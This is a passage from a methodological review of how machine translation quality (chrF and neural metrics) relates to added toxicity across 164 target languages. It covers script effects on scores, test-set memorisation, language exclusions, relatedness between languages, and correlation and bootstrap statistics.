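Alastruey and colleagues compared metric scores with human ratings for translations between Swedish and English and between Italian and Romanian. The scores usually matched human ratings for obvious hallucinations and reversed meanings. This result is more favourable than the Arabic one, perhaps because some of the metrics were trained on human ratings. But when a single key word was wrong, the metrics often scored the sentence much too high. In one case, a Swedish sentence about cucumbers became an English sentence about tomatoes. The rating guidelines give this error a 2 out of 5, but the metrics penalised it less. Many cases of added toxicity, such as "malparit" for "gangly",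 are also single wrong words in otherwise good sentences.

### Why scores differ between target languages

Another weakness of the correlation in the 164-language test is that it relies on a chrF of 50 meaning roughly the same quality in every target language.

Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) avoid that assumption in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*. They translated between all pairs of 44 languages with three families of language models. Because chrF depends strongly on the target language's writing system, they calculated correlations separately for each target language and then averaged them. The 164-language test instead fixes the source and varies the target.

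Their scores for one Gemma 3 model, averaged over all source languages, were 62.4 for translation into English, 49.7 into Italian, 44.2 into Arabic, 27.0 into Japanese and 21.5 into Chinese. Although Chinese has plenty of training data, translation into it scored 28 points lower than translation into Italian. That gap is larger than the 25 points that separate NLLB-200's best-resourced target languages from its worst-resourced ones on a similar test.

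The main reason is that a Chinese character carries more information than a Latin letter. Suppose a system translates "My friend drinks tea" as "My friend drinks water". The English reference has 18 characters, and the mistake leaves a chrF of 76.6. The Chinese reference, 我的朋友喝茶。, has seven characters including the full stop, and the same mistake changes one of them. But that character appears in a third of the 2-grams and all of the 6-grams, so the score drops to 49.3.

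The chrF settings add to the gap between the Chinese and Italian scores. Al Ali and colleagues counted words as well as characters, as chrF++ does, and Chinese has no spaces between words. If word unigrams and bigrams contributed nothing, the Chinese score would be three quarters of the score from characters alone. Correcting for this would raise it from 21.5 to about 29, still far below the Italian score.

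Word structure affects chrF scores even among languages with the same alphabet. Turkish expresses "in our houses" as one word, "evlerimizde", and "from our houses" as "evlerimizden". Confusing the two gives a chrF of 97.6 in Turkish, where the error adds one letter, and 72.0 in English. In this example, chrF penalizes the error less in the language that puts grammatical information in short endings. chrF++ penalizes the Turkish error more than chrF does because the whole word no longer matches.

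The score also depends on how literal the reference is. A literal machine translation will match a reference that follows the English closely much better than one that rephrases it. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen had only a free literary translation as their reference, so they did not base any claims on chrF++. They argue that such a score mostly measures agreement with one translator's wording. FLORES-200 references are less free than literary prose, but different people wrote them in each language, and they may not have been equally literal.

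The lower end of the scale also varies. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen measured a floor for each language by pairing references with unrelated sentences. These pairs got a chrF++ of 11.5 in English and between 9.3 and 10.8 in the Uralic languages they studied. Translations into the four endangered languages scored only 2.0 to 5.4, so they resembled the reference less than a random sentence in the same language would. Many outputs were in the wrong language or repeated the same text over and over.

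Such a floor would be easy to calculate for all 164 languages, since FLORES-200 already contains the references. Publishing it beside each score would show which low scores mean that the system barely works. Scores far above the floor would still not be comparable across languages, as the partly correct translations in the Turkish and Chinese examples show.

### Scores inflated by familiar test sentences

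A high score can also mean that the model has seen the test. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Translation or Recitation*, examined why reported results vary so much among languages with extremely little data. They propose four measures of how hard a dataset is:

- how many pieces the model's tokeniser splits its words into
- how far a system could get by retrieving similar training sentences
- how much of the language the model saw in pre-training
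- how diverse the texts are

They found that overlap between training and test data, together with exposure in pre-training, explained much of the variation that readers might attribute to better models.

Exposure to a language and overlap with the test need different treatment, because reading more of a language may make a model better at translating it, while overlap raises the score without improving other translations. Chen and colleagues also compared results from different datasets, whereas FLORES-200 uses the same sentences for every language. This removes differences in subject matter, but a model could still have memorised the translations in only some languages.

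*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) found evidence of this in one of two language models. It tested Bloomz and Llama on FLORES in every direction among 15 languages, and Llama showed little sign of having seen the test. Bloomz had suspiciously high BLEU scores in some directions, and tests on other texts in Malayalam, Odia and Tamil pointed to memorisation rather than skill. Bloomz also scored above 10 BLEU when translating from Ewe and Māori, which it does not support, into a few target languages. A likely explanation is that it had memorised the target sentences and could produce them from very slight cues in the source.

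This complicates a correlation across target languages because the inflation is specific to particular targets. It is less of a concern for the 164-language test, whose model was released with FLORES-200. Anyone repeating the test with a recent language model would need fresh sentences, or at least a check for memorisation.

These distortions pull the correlation towards zero when they are unrelated to toxicity, as uneven word lists do, but some may be related to it. In a language with many word endings, chrF may be lenient and a word list may miss inflected insults. The language would then appear to have better translation and less added toxicity, which would make the correlation more negative even if quality and toxicity were unrelated.

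### How well metrics match human judgment

Metrics that don't rely on matching characters might seem the obvious solution. Alastruey and colleagues compared several of them with chrF++ on Met-BOUQuET, a collection of human ratings covering 161 translation directions. Raters scored each translation from 1 to 5, mainly for how well it preserved the meaning. For each metric and each direction, the researchers calculated Spearman's rho between metric scores and human ratings, and then averaged over directions. (Spearman's rho compares two rankings and runs from -1 to +1.)

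The strongest metric overall was their own BLASER 3, a small neural network that can compare the embeddings of the source and the translation without a reference. The table gives each metric's best result among the variants tested. "High" means at least 50 million sentence pairs of training data, and "low" covers everything else, including many languages that would not count as low-resource in the 164-language test.

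| Source → target | Directions | chrF++ | BLASER 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High → high | 34 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Low → high | 36 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| High → low | 32 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Low → low | 42 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

chrF++ is mediocre but steady, while BLASER 3 is much better when the target language has plenty of data. Translation from English into most of the world's languages belongs in the "high → low" row, where the advantage shrinks to 0.05. In an earlier comparison on 19 directions out of English, BLASER 3 reached 0.46 and an outside metric, MetricX, reached 0.47. Replacing chrF with a neural metric would therefore bring only a modest gain in the kind of translation that matters here.

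chrF can still be useful for whole test sets despite a correlation of 0.42 for single sentences, since much of the error averages out. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen had a linguist accept or reject one model's English translations from four languages under three conditions. Across the twelve combinations, the correlation between chrF++ and the number of accepted translations was 0.98. The sample is small and covers only one model, but it suggests that average chrF++ can track quality well when the target language stays the same.

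Neither result shows that scores are comparable between target languages. Alastruey and colleagues ranked translations within one direction at a time, so if a metric gave every Italian translation 20 extra points, its Spearman correlation for English to Italian would not change. They caution that evaluation metrics are generally not meant for comparing different target languages and may be less demanding when the target is not English. This caution concerns results from xCOMET, a neural metric, so the problem extends beyond chrF.

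Many metrics also fail to detect when a translation is in the wrong language. Multiplying each score by a language identifier's confidence that the output was in the right language raised BLASER 3 without references from 0.47 to 0.52 on average, but slightly lowered chrF++, from 0.41 to 0.40. English to Egyptian Arabic remained one of the hardest cases. Raters marked translations down for using Modern Standard Arabic and for problems with fluency, and no metric reflected either problem.

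Al Ali and colleagues propose a score designed to depend less on the target language. It is the pointwise mutual information between source and translation:

PMI = log [p(translation | source) ÷ p(translation)]

Both probabilities come from the translating model and are averaged per token on the log scale. The score is high if knowing the source makes the translation much more likely. If text in a language is generally easy or hard to predict, this should affect both probabilities and largely cancel out.

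With two of the base models, PMI correlated with chrF at about 0.96 within a target language and showed less clustering by language. With the instruction-tuned Gemma 3, the correlation on FLORES fell to 0.26, possibly because the test was in the model's training data. The researchers recommend PMI only for comparisons within one model. PMI would also be awkward to use with NLLB-200, which is designed to take a source sentence and does not readily give the probability of a translation without one.

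### Different sentences for quality and toxicity

The 164-language test measured quality on the formal prose of FLORES-200 and toxicity on the short conversational sentences of HolisticBias. A system trained mostly on formal text in some language could translate FLORES-200 well but HolisticBias badly.

*ReSeTOX* also used both datasets. It measured quality with chrF on FLORES-200, and on HolisticBias with the similarity between LaBSE embeddings of the English sentence and its translation, which needs no reference translation. Of the six languages it reports in detail, French had nearly the highest chrF, at 68.9, but the lowest LaBSE similarity, at 0.79. Spanish had the lowest chrF, at 54.9, and a similarity of 0.85. This only weakly suggests that chrF and LaBSE similarity can rank languages differently, because the LaBSE scores cover only translations that the detector had flagged as toxic,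 and embedding similarity may itself be biased between languages.

How much the mismatch matters depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether existing FLORES-200 scores can replace a toxicity test should correlate exactly those scores with toxicity. A weak correlation is then a valid answer whatever its cause, if the toxicity rates are sound.

The mismatch is more serious for the claim that translation quality and added toxicity are unrelated. Suppose FLORES-200 chrF correlated at 0.7 with true quality on HolisticBias, and the rest of its variation was unrelated to toxicity. A true correlation of -0.30 between quality and toxicity would then appear as -0.21. Nobody has measured the actual correlation between chrF and quality on HolisticBias, so it is unknown how much the test may have understated the relation.

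### What a better test would cost

A stronger design would have bilingual raters judge a sample of the HolisticBias translations in each language. The five-point scale used for Met-BOUQuET defines each score, so a 2 in Turkish should mean roughly the same as a 2 in Chinese. Raters in some languages may still be stricter than in others, and a shared set of calibration examples would help detect that.

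With 300 sentences per language, the raters would need to judge 49,200 translations, making 98,400 judgments if two people rated each one. If ratings within a language had a standard deviation of 1.5, each language's average would have a margin of error of about ±0.17 points. This is small compared with the differences Alastruey and colleagues found. In their second round of ratings, the baseline systems averaged 3.45 when translating between better-resourced languages, but 1.61 when translating from better-resourced into less-resourced ones.

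That second round involved 854 sentences in 57 directions, each translated by two systems, or about 97,000 translations. One large project has thus already done at least as much rating as 164 languages would need. Finding qualified raters would be harder, since that round covered only 80 languages. The researchers also had to cancel several directions because more than 80% of the first translations got the lowest possible score.

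When quality is judged on the same sentences used to measure toxicity, a toxic mistranslation also lowers the quality rating. At the average added toxicity rate of 0.36%, a language's average rating would fall by only about 0.01, even if every toxic translation scored 1 instead of 4.

A reference-free metric such as BLASER 3 could score the translations without any new human work, and it adds only 9 million parameters to its encoder. It should not be combined with OmniTOX, because both use the same encoder, but a word-list detector would avoid that overlap. BLASER 3 would also need the adjustment for wrong-language output, and its accuracy for low-resource targets would remain limited.

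Reference-free metrics are no better than chrF at measuring harm. When *ReSeTOX* removed much of the toxicity from Russian translations, their LaBSE similarity to the English fell from 0.84 to 0.77. Part of that drop may be justified, since the method sometimes deletes a word or replaces it with an unrelated one, but removing obscenities clearly did little to raise the score.

Human ratings could make metric scores more comparable. Alastruey and colleagues fitted a curve that converts MetricX scores into expected human ratings, and used it to estimate how many languages their models understand. They did this only for translation into English, where the target language is always the same. For translation out of English, each target language might need its own curve, and fitting one requires human ratings in that language. A metric could extend those ratings to more sentences and systems, but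 it couldn't replace them.

A researcher could also avoid comparing languages by translating HolisticBias with ten systems, correlating chrF with added toxicity across the ten within each target language, and averaging the correlations, much as Al Ali and colleagues do with alignment. This would show whether better systems add less toxicity in a given language, but not whether languages with better translation have less added toxicity. It would also require about 776 million translations instead of 77.6 million, unless the researcher used only a sample of the sentences.

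## Choosing the languages and covering low-resource ones

Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues started with 200 target languages and kept 164. They name the 36 they excluded, so readers can check which kinds of languages the sample lacks.

### From 200 languages to 164

The largest group of excluded languages has 27, including Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Burmese and Thai. The researchers could not separate words in these languages reliably enough to match them against a list. Another seven (Japanese, Korean, Hungarian, Yue Chinese, Standard Tibetan, and Tamasheq in two scripts) had problems in their output, such as untranslated English, that made it hard to tell which English word each translated word came from. The last two, Igbo and Pangasinan, had word lists with many entries that are toxic only in some contexts.

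Since 27, 7 and 2 already add up to 36, the rule excluding languages with toxicity rates above 5% cannot have removed any more languages. It most likely applies to Igbo and Pangasinan.

Many of the missing languages are large. Hindi and Bengali each have more than 200 million speakers, and Japanese, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil and Korean each have tens of millions or more. Thirty of the 36 missing languages count as low-resource, including Telugu and Marathi. Excluding the 36 lowered the share of low-resource languages only slightly, from 74% to 71%, but raised the share of languages written in the Latin alphabet from 63% to 74%.

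Of the 27 missing languages, only Thai, Lao, Khmer, Burmese and Shan are normally written without spaces between words. Many of the others are probably missing because common programming tools don't count Indic vowel signs as word characters. A program that splits text at every non-word character then breaks the word हिन्दी ("Hindi") into ह, न and द. If that is what happened, a splitter that treats vowel signs as parts of words could restore a large share of the missing languages with little work.

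Hungarian should be even easier to restore. The researchers needed word alignments to trace the source of toxic words, but calculating a correlation requires only a toxicity rate and a chrF score for each language. Hungarian uses spaces and the Latin alphabet, so the detector could have searched it like any other language.

### Losing a whole kind of language

Excluding languages by script removes related languages together. The sample has no Dravidian language, although the set of 200 had four (Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam). It also has no relative of Thai. Of 19 Indo-Aryan languages, only Urdu, Sindhi and Kashmiri remain, all in Arabic script. Urdu is included without Hindi, even though speakers of the two can understand each other in everyday conversation.

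The missing Indian languages would have been unusually informative because some of them have scarce data but fairly good translation. On FLORES, the largest version of NLLB-200 reaches a chrF++ between 45.7 and 55.9 when translating into eight of the low-resource ones, compared with an average of 41.9 for all low-resource target languages. Elsewhere, scarce data and poor translation tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them added toxicity is related to. Tamil is one of the low-resource languages with fairly good translation, and earlier work on another model found many toxic hallucinations in it.

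The researchers applied the word-splitting rule inconsistently. They kept Simplified and Traditional Chinese, which are written without spaces, and Dzongkha, which marks syllables instead of words. Chinese gets low chrF scores partly because of its script, and the detector found almost no toxicity in it. The two Chinese data points therefore pull a negative correlation towards zero, or even make it positive, for reasons unrelated to how well the system translates.

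### Removing languages because their rates are high

The 5% rule is also risky because it selects languages by the quantity being studied. The table shows eight invented languages in which better translation goes with less added toxicity.

| Language | chrF | Added-toxicity rate | Kept under a 5% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8.0% | No |
| B | 25 | 1.0% | Yes |
| C | 30 | 6.5% | No |
| D | 35 | 2.0% | Yes |
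| E | 45 | 3.0% | Yes |
| F | 50 | 0.5% | Yes |
| G | 55 | 2.0% | Yes |
| H | 60 | 1.0% | Yes |

Across all eight languages, Pearson's r is -0.64, and the rate of added toxicity is about 1.2 percentage points lower for every 10 additional points of chrF. Without A and C, r is -0.04 and the difference is only 0.03 percentage points. The slope nearly disappears because the rule removed the badly translated languages with a lot of added toxicity and kept the badly translated ones with little.

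Removing languages A and C would be right if their word lists were defective, but a high rate of added toxicity doesn't prove that by itself, because translations that really do add toxicity also produce a high rate. It is safer to have native speakers judge the word lists, or a sample of the hits, before anyone calculates the rates. The tester can then publish the correlation with and without the rejected languages.

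In the 164-language test, the rule probably had little effect on the result. It excluded at most a few languages, and the largest NLLB-200 model translates into Igbo with a chrF++ of 41.4, not far below its average of 45.3 for all target languages. A language near the average chrF has little influence on the slope, even if its toxicity is high. Pangasinan could matter more if its chrF is far from the average.

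### Why low-resource languages matter most

Languages at the ends of the chrF scale have the most influence on a fitted line, and those at the low end are mostly low-resource. Leaving them out narrows the range of quality. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, selecting languages by chrF does not change the slope, but it does weaken the correlation:

r in the narrower sample = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

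Here u is the standard deviation of chrF in the narrower sample divided by its standard deviation in the full one. If the correlation in the full sample is -0.40 and the narrower sample has half the spread, r weakens to -0.21. A tester who used only well-resourced languages could easily conclude that quality hardly matters.

Added toxicity is hardest to measure in low-resource languages. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues warn that word lists translated from English may contain translation errors and entries that make sense mainly in English, and that the available translators may have too little cultural variety. In a language with few professional translators, one person's knowledge of insults may largely determine what the detector can find.

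Native speakers checked only one of the 117 low-resource languages in the sample, Kinyarwanda, and seven of the 47 others. The correlation depends on the detector working equally well at both ends of the quality scale, and these checks give almost no information about whether it does.

Quality metrics can also be unreliable for low-resource languages. Alastruey and colleagues found some of the weakest agreement between metrics and human raters in translation from French to Zarma and from English to Plains Cree. Very few of those translations were good, so there was little difference in quality to rank. In such cases, a low average score may still be correct, but it cannot reliably distinguish a bad system from a slightly better one.

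More money might not solve the shortage of annotators. Alastruey and colleagues describe communities in which older people speak the local language fluently and the national language as a second language, while younger people know English but speak the local language less well, so it may be hard to find someone who can judge both an English sentence and its translation. The researchers suggest pairing such languages with one that their speakers know well, such as Spanish for K'iche' in Guatemala. For a toxicity test, this would mean first translating HolisticBias into Spanish and checking that the Spanish version has no added toxicity.

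Choosing only low-resource languages that already have good test data may give an unrepresentative sample. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* used machine translation to extend four language-understanding tests to as many as 198 languages. Models did up to 7% better on the low-resource languages in the original tests than on low-resource languages in general. The high-resource languages in the original tests were more representative. These tests did not measure translation, but translation tests could have the same bias, since a language with existing test data is likely to have more training data as well.

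Whether a language is low-resource also depends on the model. Indonesian is among the three languages with the most training data in the multilingual model XLM-R, but only thirteenth in mT5. A repeat of the test should classify languages by the data its own system was trained on. Even that is imperfect, since Alastruey and colleagues found good translation for some languages with fewer than 1,000 sentence pairs, probably because the model could draw on closely related languages with more data.

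### Coverage in 2026

Machine translation now covers far more languages than anyone has tested for toxicity. Alastruey and colleagues' models translate from about 1,600 languages and produce non-trivial output in about 1,200. Their OmniTOX classifier accepts text in all 1,600, so in principle a tester could calculate an added-toxicity rate for each of the 1,200 target languages.

Labelled sentences for checking the classifier exist in only 30 languages, and English and Spanish supply about 40% of its training examples. Alastruey and colleagues warn that this imbalance may bias it towards Western ideas of what is toxic. Their added-toxicity test covered 207 languages, so most of them had no labelled data.

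Closing part of this gap looks feasible. A test set of 200 sentences in each of the 207 languages would need 41,400 labels, less than half as many as the existing 30-language dataset has. Languages with the lowest chrF scores should be labeled first, because errors there distort the correlation most. Until these labels exist, a correlation over 1,200 languages would have many more points than the 2022 test but could easily be less trustworthy.

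### Related languages as data points

Adding languages to the sample also provides less evidence than the number added suggests if the new languages resemble the old ones. The 164 languages include Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, which are mutually intelligible, and both written standards of Norwegian. These similar languages share vocabulary and probably some word-list entries, and training on one improves translation into the others. Banjar, a language of Borneo, is counted twice, once in Latin script and once in Arabic script. Its Arabic-script FLORES references are transliterated from the Latin ones, so the two Banjar results are not independent evidence.

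Researchers who compare cultures call this Galton's problem. According to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), Francis Galton pointed out in 1889 that societies with a shared history may have inherited or copied the same customs. In 1985, Felsenstein showed that related species cause the same difficulty in biology. In both cases, statistical tests that assume independent observations exaggerate how significant a result is.

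In *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, Roberts and Winters (2013) found correlations between unlikely pairs of variables, such as a country's traffic accidents and the number of its languages. They argue that shared descent and the spread of customs between neighbours make such spurious correlations much more likely.

*Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2025) gives a more serious example. Across the world, languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct speech sounds. But small populations and small sound inventories are both concentrated in Australia, Oceania and the Americas. Within each large region, the trend is weak and can be positive or negative. Most of the overall correlation therefore comes from differences between a handful of regions, even though the graph has a point for every language.

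The same thing could happen in reverse with chrF and toxicity. Suppose better translation goes with less toxicity within every language family, but one family has both better translation and a more sensitive word list than the rest. The difference between families would then raise the overall correlation while the trend within them lowered it, and the two could cancel out.

Most of this literature is about false positives, and the 164-language test reported no relation at all. For a null correlation, the danger is an interval that is too narrow, so that the test seems to rule out correlations that it cannot. How much too narrow depends on how strongly both quantities cluster by family. A rough formula for the number of independent languages that would give the same precision is:

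effective number ≈ n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × a × b]

Here n is the number of languages, a is the share of the variation in chrF that lies between families, and b is the same share for toxicity. The size of the family that an average language belongs to is m. In this sample m is 35, because 62 of the 164 languages are Indo-European and 33 belong to the Atlantic-Congo family of Africa. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the 164 languages give about as much information as 37 independent ones. A fuller calculation, which accounts for the overall averages coming from the same languages, gives nearly 50. The correct interval would then be about twice as wide as one calculated as if every language were independent.

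Those values of a and b are invented, and the loss would be zero if toxicity did not cluster by family. The published results contain only hints of such clustering. Two of the six languages with rates above 2%, Luo and Southwestern Dinka, are among the three Nilotic languages in the sample. These may be two separate faults, though, because the toxic words in Luo almost always correspond to "worst", while more than half of those in Dinka correspond to the noun for a person.

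Translation quality can also differ a great deal between related languages. Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez (2025), in *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages*, trained the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 further on Guarani Mbya and Nheengatu, two related languages of Brazil. This raised the chrF of translation into Portuguese from 15.8 to 40.2 for Guarani Mbya and from 17.3 to 66.9 for Nheengatu. Starting from the 3.3-billion-parameter model barely changed the gap. Nheengatu had about twice as much training data, but its score fell to the level of Guarani Mbya only when they cut the data to a very small amount.

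Part of that gap may come from the test sentences, which were different for each language. Many Nheengatu translations were also nearly perfect. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a whole family as a single observation. The 164-language test has fewer than 164 independent points, but more than one per family.

### Allowing for relatedness

The oldest remedy is to pick one language from each family, as *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) describes. In the 164-language sample, this leaves 18 languages, counting Basque and Esperanto as families of their own. With 18 languages, only a correlation stronger than about ±0.47 could be distinguished from zero. A tester can repeat the draw many times so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of languages, but each draw still has only 18.

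Resampling whole families keeps all the data. The tester draws families at random, with replacement, includes every language in each family drawn, and recalculates the correlation. Over many repetitions, the results vary more than they would if the tester drew single languages, so the confidence interval is wider. This works poorly when one family dominates, such as Indo-European, because some resamples will have none of its languages and others will have three copies of each one. Resampling smaller groups, such as Germanic or Romance, gives steadier results but ignores more distant relationships.

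Another option is a regression with a term for each family:

toxicity rate = constant + slope × chrF + family effect + script effect + error

The family effect accounts for whatever makes toxicity high or low across a family, and the script effect does the same for a writing system. If the model treats these effects as random draws from a common distribution, a family with only one or two members does not need a separately estimated constant. Adding each family's average chrF as another predictor lets the model estimate separately whether better-translated languages have less toxicity than their relatives and whether better-translated families have less than other families, instead of combining both in a single slope.

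A language-family term may not fully account for the links between languages. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed the 100 most-cited comparisons of countries on economic development and values. Few controlled for links between countries, and in simulations most of the usual controls did not reduce false positives enough. Languages borrow words from neighbours outside their family, and translation systems add other links. Some of the Arabic varieties in FLORES-200 also have references adapted from the Modern Standard Arabic ones. Counting the word-list entries two languages share would measure one of these links directly.

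Separate correlations by resource level and script are simpler and easier to interpret. The sample would split into 117 low-resource and 47 high-resource languages, or into 121 in Latin script and 43 in others. These groups are small enough that, even if all 47 high-resource languages were independent, a correlation weaker than about ±0.29 would be indistinguishable from zero. A clear difference between the groups would be a reason to distrust the overall correlation, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the overall correlation is reliable.

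### A coverage table to publish

Readers can apply these remedies only if the tester publishes the data for each language: its family, script and resource level, the chrF score, the number of translations and hits, the length of the word list, and the results of any human check. The data should also list excluded languages, with the reason for each exclusion and the language's rate if the tester calculated one. A summary by family makes the gaps easy to see. The one below covers the 164-language test and uses counts from the published language lists.

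| Family | In the set | Excluded | Tested | Low-resource among tested | Checked by native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | 78 | 16 | 62 | 35 | 4 |
| Atlantic-Congo | 34 | 1 | 33 | 28 | 1 |
| Afro-Asiatic | 20 | 2 | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| Austronesian | 19 | 1 | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| Turkic | 11 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Sino-Tibetan | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Dravidian | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tai-Kadai (Thai and relatives) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
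| Austroasiatic | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uralic | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Japanese and Korean | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten others, including Basque | 14 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 36 | 164 | 117 | 8 |

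## Computing the correlation and its bootstrap interval

Once every target language has a chrF score and an added-toxicity rate, the correlation is easy to calculate, but it is harder to judge how far to trust it. A coefficient of -0.06 could mean that quality and toxicity are unrelated, or that a modest relation happened not to show in these languages.

### Pearson's r and Spearman's rho

Let xᵢ be the chrF score of language i and yᵢ its added-toxicity rate, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages over all n languages. Pearson's r is

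r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

A language raises r if it is above average on both measures or below average on both, and lowers r if it is above average on one and below average on the other. The denominator keeps r between -1 and +1.

Spearman's rho uses ranks instead of the values themselves. If dᵢ is the difference between a language's chrF rank and its toxicity rank, and no two languages tie, then

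rho = 1 − 6 × Σdᵢ² ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

When languages tie, for instance because they have no hits, the tester gives each the average of their ranks and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks.

The two coefficients can differ a lot when the data are skewed, as added-toxicity rates are. With an average rate of 0.36%, one language at 4% adds as much to the sum of squared deviations as nearly 200 languages at 0.1%. Pearson's r therefore depends heavily on the chrF scores of the few languages with high rates.

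Bacteria counts in drinking water have a distribution of the same shape. *Fecal Indicator Bacteria Data to Characterize Drinking Water Quality in Low-Resource Settings* compares the two coefficients for the correlation between *E. coli* and other coliform bacteria in household water. Pearson's r was 0.20 and Spearman's rho 0.37 in samples from Bangladesh, and 0.38 and 0.56 in samples from Congo. With r alone, the relation would have seemed much weaker.

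Reporting Spearman's rho as well has little downside, even if the data are normally distributed. In simulations with such data, *Robust Correlation Analyses* found Pearson's r closer to the true correlation than rho, but by 0.03 at most.

Spearman's rho also has a weakness, because it treats the step from the tenth-lowest rate to the eleventh-lowest as equal to the step from second-highest to highest. At least 57 languages, a third of those in the test, had rates below 0.1%, and their order may reflect small differences between word lists more than the translation system's behavior.

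Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues report only Pearson's r for chrF, which was -0.06. They report both Pearson's r (+0.02) and Spearman's rho (+0.13) for the correlation between each language's toxicity and its average source contribution, an estimate of how much the model relies on the source sentence when it chooses a word. Those two coefficients differ by 0.11, so rho for chrF could plausibly differ from r by a similar amount, in either direction.

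Another way to handle skew is to transform the rates before calculating r. Taking logarithms compresses the high values but stretches the low ones. On a log scale, the gap between half a hit and 50 hits is as large as the gap between 50 and 5,000. Zero has no logarithm, so languages with no hits need a small added constant, and they can become the new outliers. A square root has a milder effect and works with zeros.

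A count model avoids the problem with zeros more neatly, because it takes the logarithm of the expected number of hits instead of the observed number:

log(expected hits) = log(number of sentences) + a + b × chrF

If b is -0.02, each additional 10 points of chrF reduces the expected rate by 18%. This estimate is arguably more useful to a developer than a correlation, which doesn't measure how much toxicity changes. Poisson regression, the simplest version, assumes that the variance of the hits equals their expected number. For an average language with 1,700 hits, the standard deviation would be about 41. The actual spread between languages is thousands of hits, so the tester needs a version that allows extra variation, such as negative binomial regression.

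### A worked example with nine varieties of Arabic

An appendix to *ReSeTOX* lists each language's chrF score on FLORES-200 and its count of toxic translations on HolisticBias. The nine varieties of Arabic are a small enough sample to work through by hand. Rank 1 is the lowest value.

| Variety | chrF | Toxic translations | chrF rank | Toxicity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisian | 33.17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
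| Moroccan | 36.57 | 78 | 2 | 3 |
| Mesopotamian | 43.25 | 241 | 3 | 4 |
| Egyptian | 44.94 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| North Levantine | 48.22 | 1,469 | 5 | 9 |
| Ta'izzi-Adeni | 48.44 | 1,062 | 6 | 8 |
| South Levantine | 51.11 | 981 | 7 | 6 |
| Najdi | 51.82 | 1,059 | 8 | 7 |
| Modern Standard | 55.05 | 252 | 9 | 5 |

These counts are not added-toxicity rates. They come from the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, which translated only sentences already flagged in an earlier run of the 3.3-billion-parameter model. The number of such sentences differs between languages, so dividing by 472,991 would be wrong. In Spanish, the larger model had 1,827 flagged translations, and *ReSeTOX* counts 981 for the smaller model. The counts leave out sentences where only the smaller model added toxicity. There must be many of these, since Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues found a slightly higher average rate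 for the smaller model (0.38%) than for the larger one (0.36%). The example shows how the arithmetic works but supports few conclusions about Arabic.

The average chrF is 45.84 and the average count is 571.8. Tunisian is 12.67 below the first and 570.8 below the second, so it adds 7,232 to the numerator of r. Modern Standard Arabic is 9.21 above average in chrF but 319.8 below in toxicity, so it takes away 2,945. Over all nine, the products add up to 18,713, and the squared deviations to 414.8 for chrF and 2,554,957 for toxicity. This gives

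r = 18,713 ÷ √(414.8 × 2,554,957) = 0.575

For Spearman's rho, the squared rank differences add up to 44, so

rho = 1 − 6 × 44 ÷ (9 × 80) = 0.633

Both are positive, meaning the varieties with better translation had more toxic translations. Taking the logarithm of each count plus one raises r to 0.70.

But with nine points, a coefficient of this size is weak evidence. Goertzen and Cribbie (2010), in *Detecting a lack of association*, simulated thousands of samples from two unrelated variables. In samples of ten cases, 14% of the coefficients exceeded 0.5 in absolute value and 40% exceeded 0.3.

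A common way to put an interval around r is Fisher's transformation, which converts r into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

The standard error of z is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. Shieh (2021), in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, notes that the transformation helps most with small samples and extreme correlations. For the Arabic data, z is 0.655 and its standard error is 1 ÷ √6, or 0.408. Going 1.96 standard errors to each side gives -0.15 and 1.45, which convert back to a 95% interval for the correlation of -0.14 to +0.90. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight negative correlation to a very strong positive one.

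Dropping a single variety can also change the result. Without Modern Standard Arabic, r rises to 0.79 and the Fisher interval becomes +0.19 to +0.96, which no longer includes zero. Without Tunisian, r falls to 0.47. Excluding Modern Standard Arabic could be justified because it is the only high-resource variety of the nine, but a tester who excludes it after seeing the result can make an inconclusive correlation look clear, so such decisions belong in a plan written beforehand.

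Adding languages can matter as much. The next three rows of the *ReSeTOX* appendix are South Azerbaijani (chrF 26.28, 578 toxic translations), Banjar in Arabic script (18.18, 91) and Central Kurdish (45.62, 25). With these, r over the twelve languages is 0.44.

### The bootstrap step by step

Fisher's interval assumes that both variables have normal distributions, which added-toxicity rates plainly do not. The bootstrap, which Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced, does without that assumption. It treats the observed data as a stand-in for the population from which they came and draws new samples from them. For a correlation over n languages, the procedure is:

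1. Put the n languages in a list, each with its chrF score and added-toxicity rate.
2. Draw n languages from the list at random, with replacement, so that some come up several times and others not at all.
3. Keep each language's two numbers together.
4. Calculate r for the resample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for instance 10,000.
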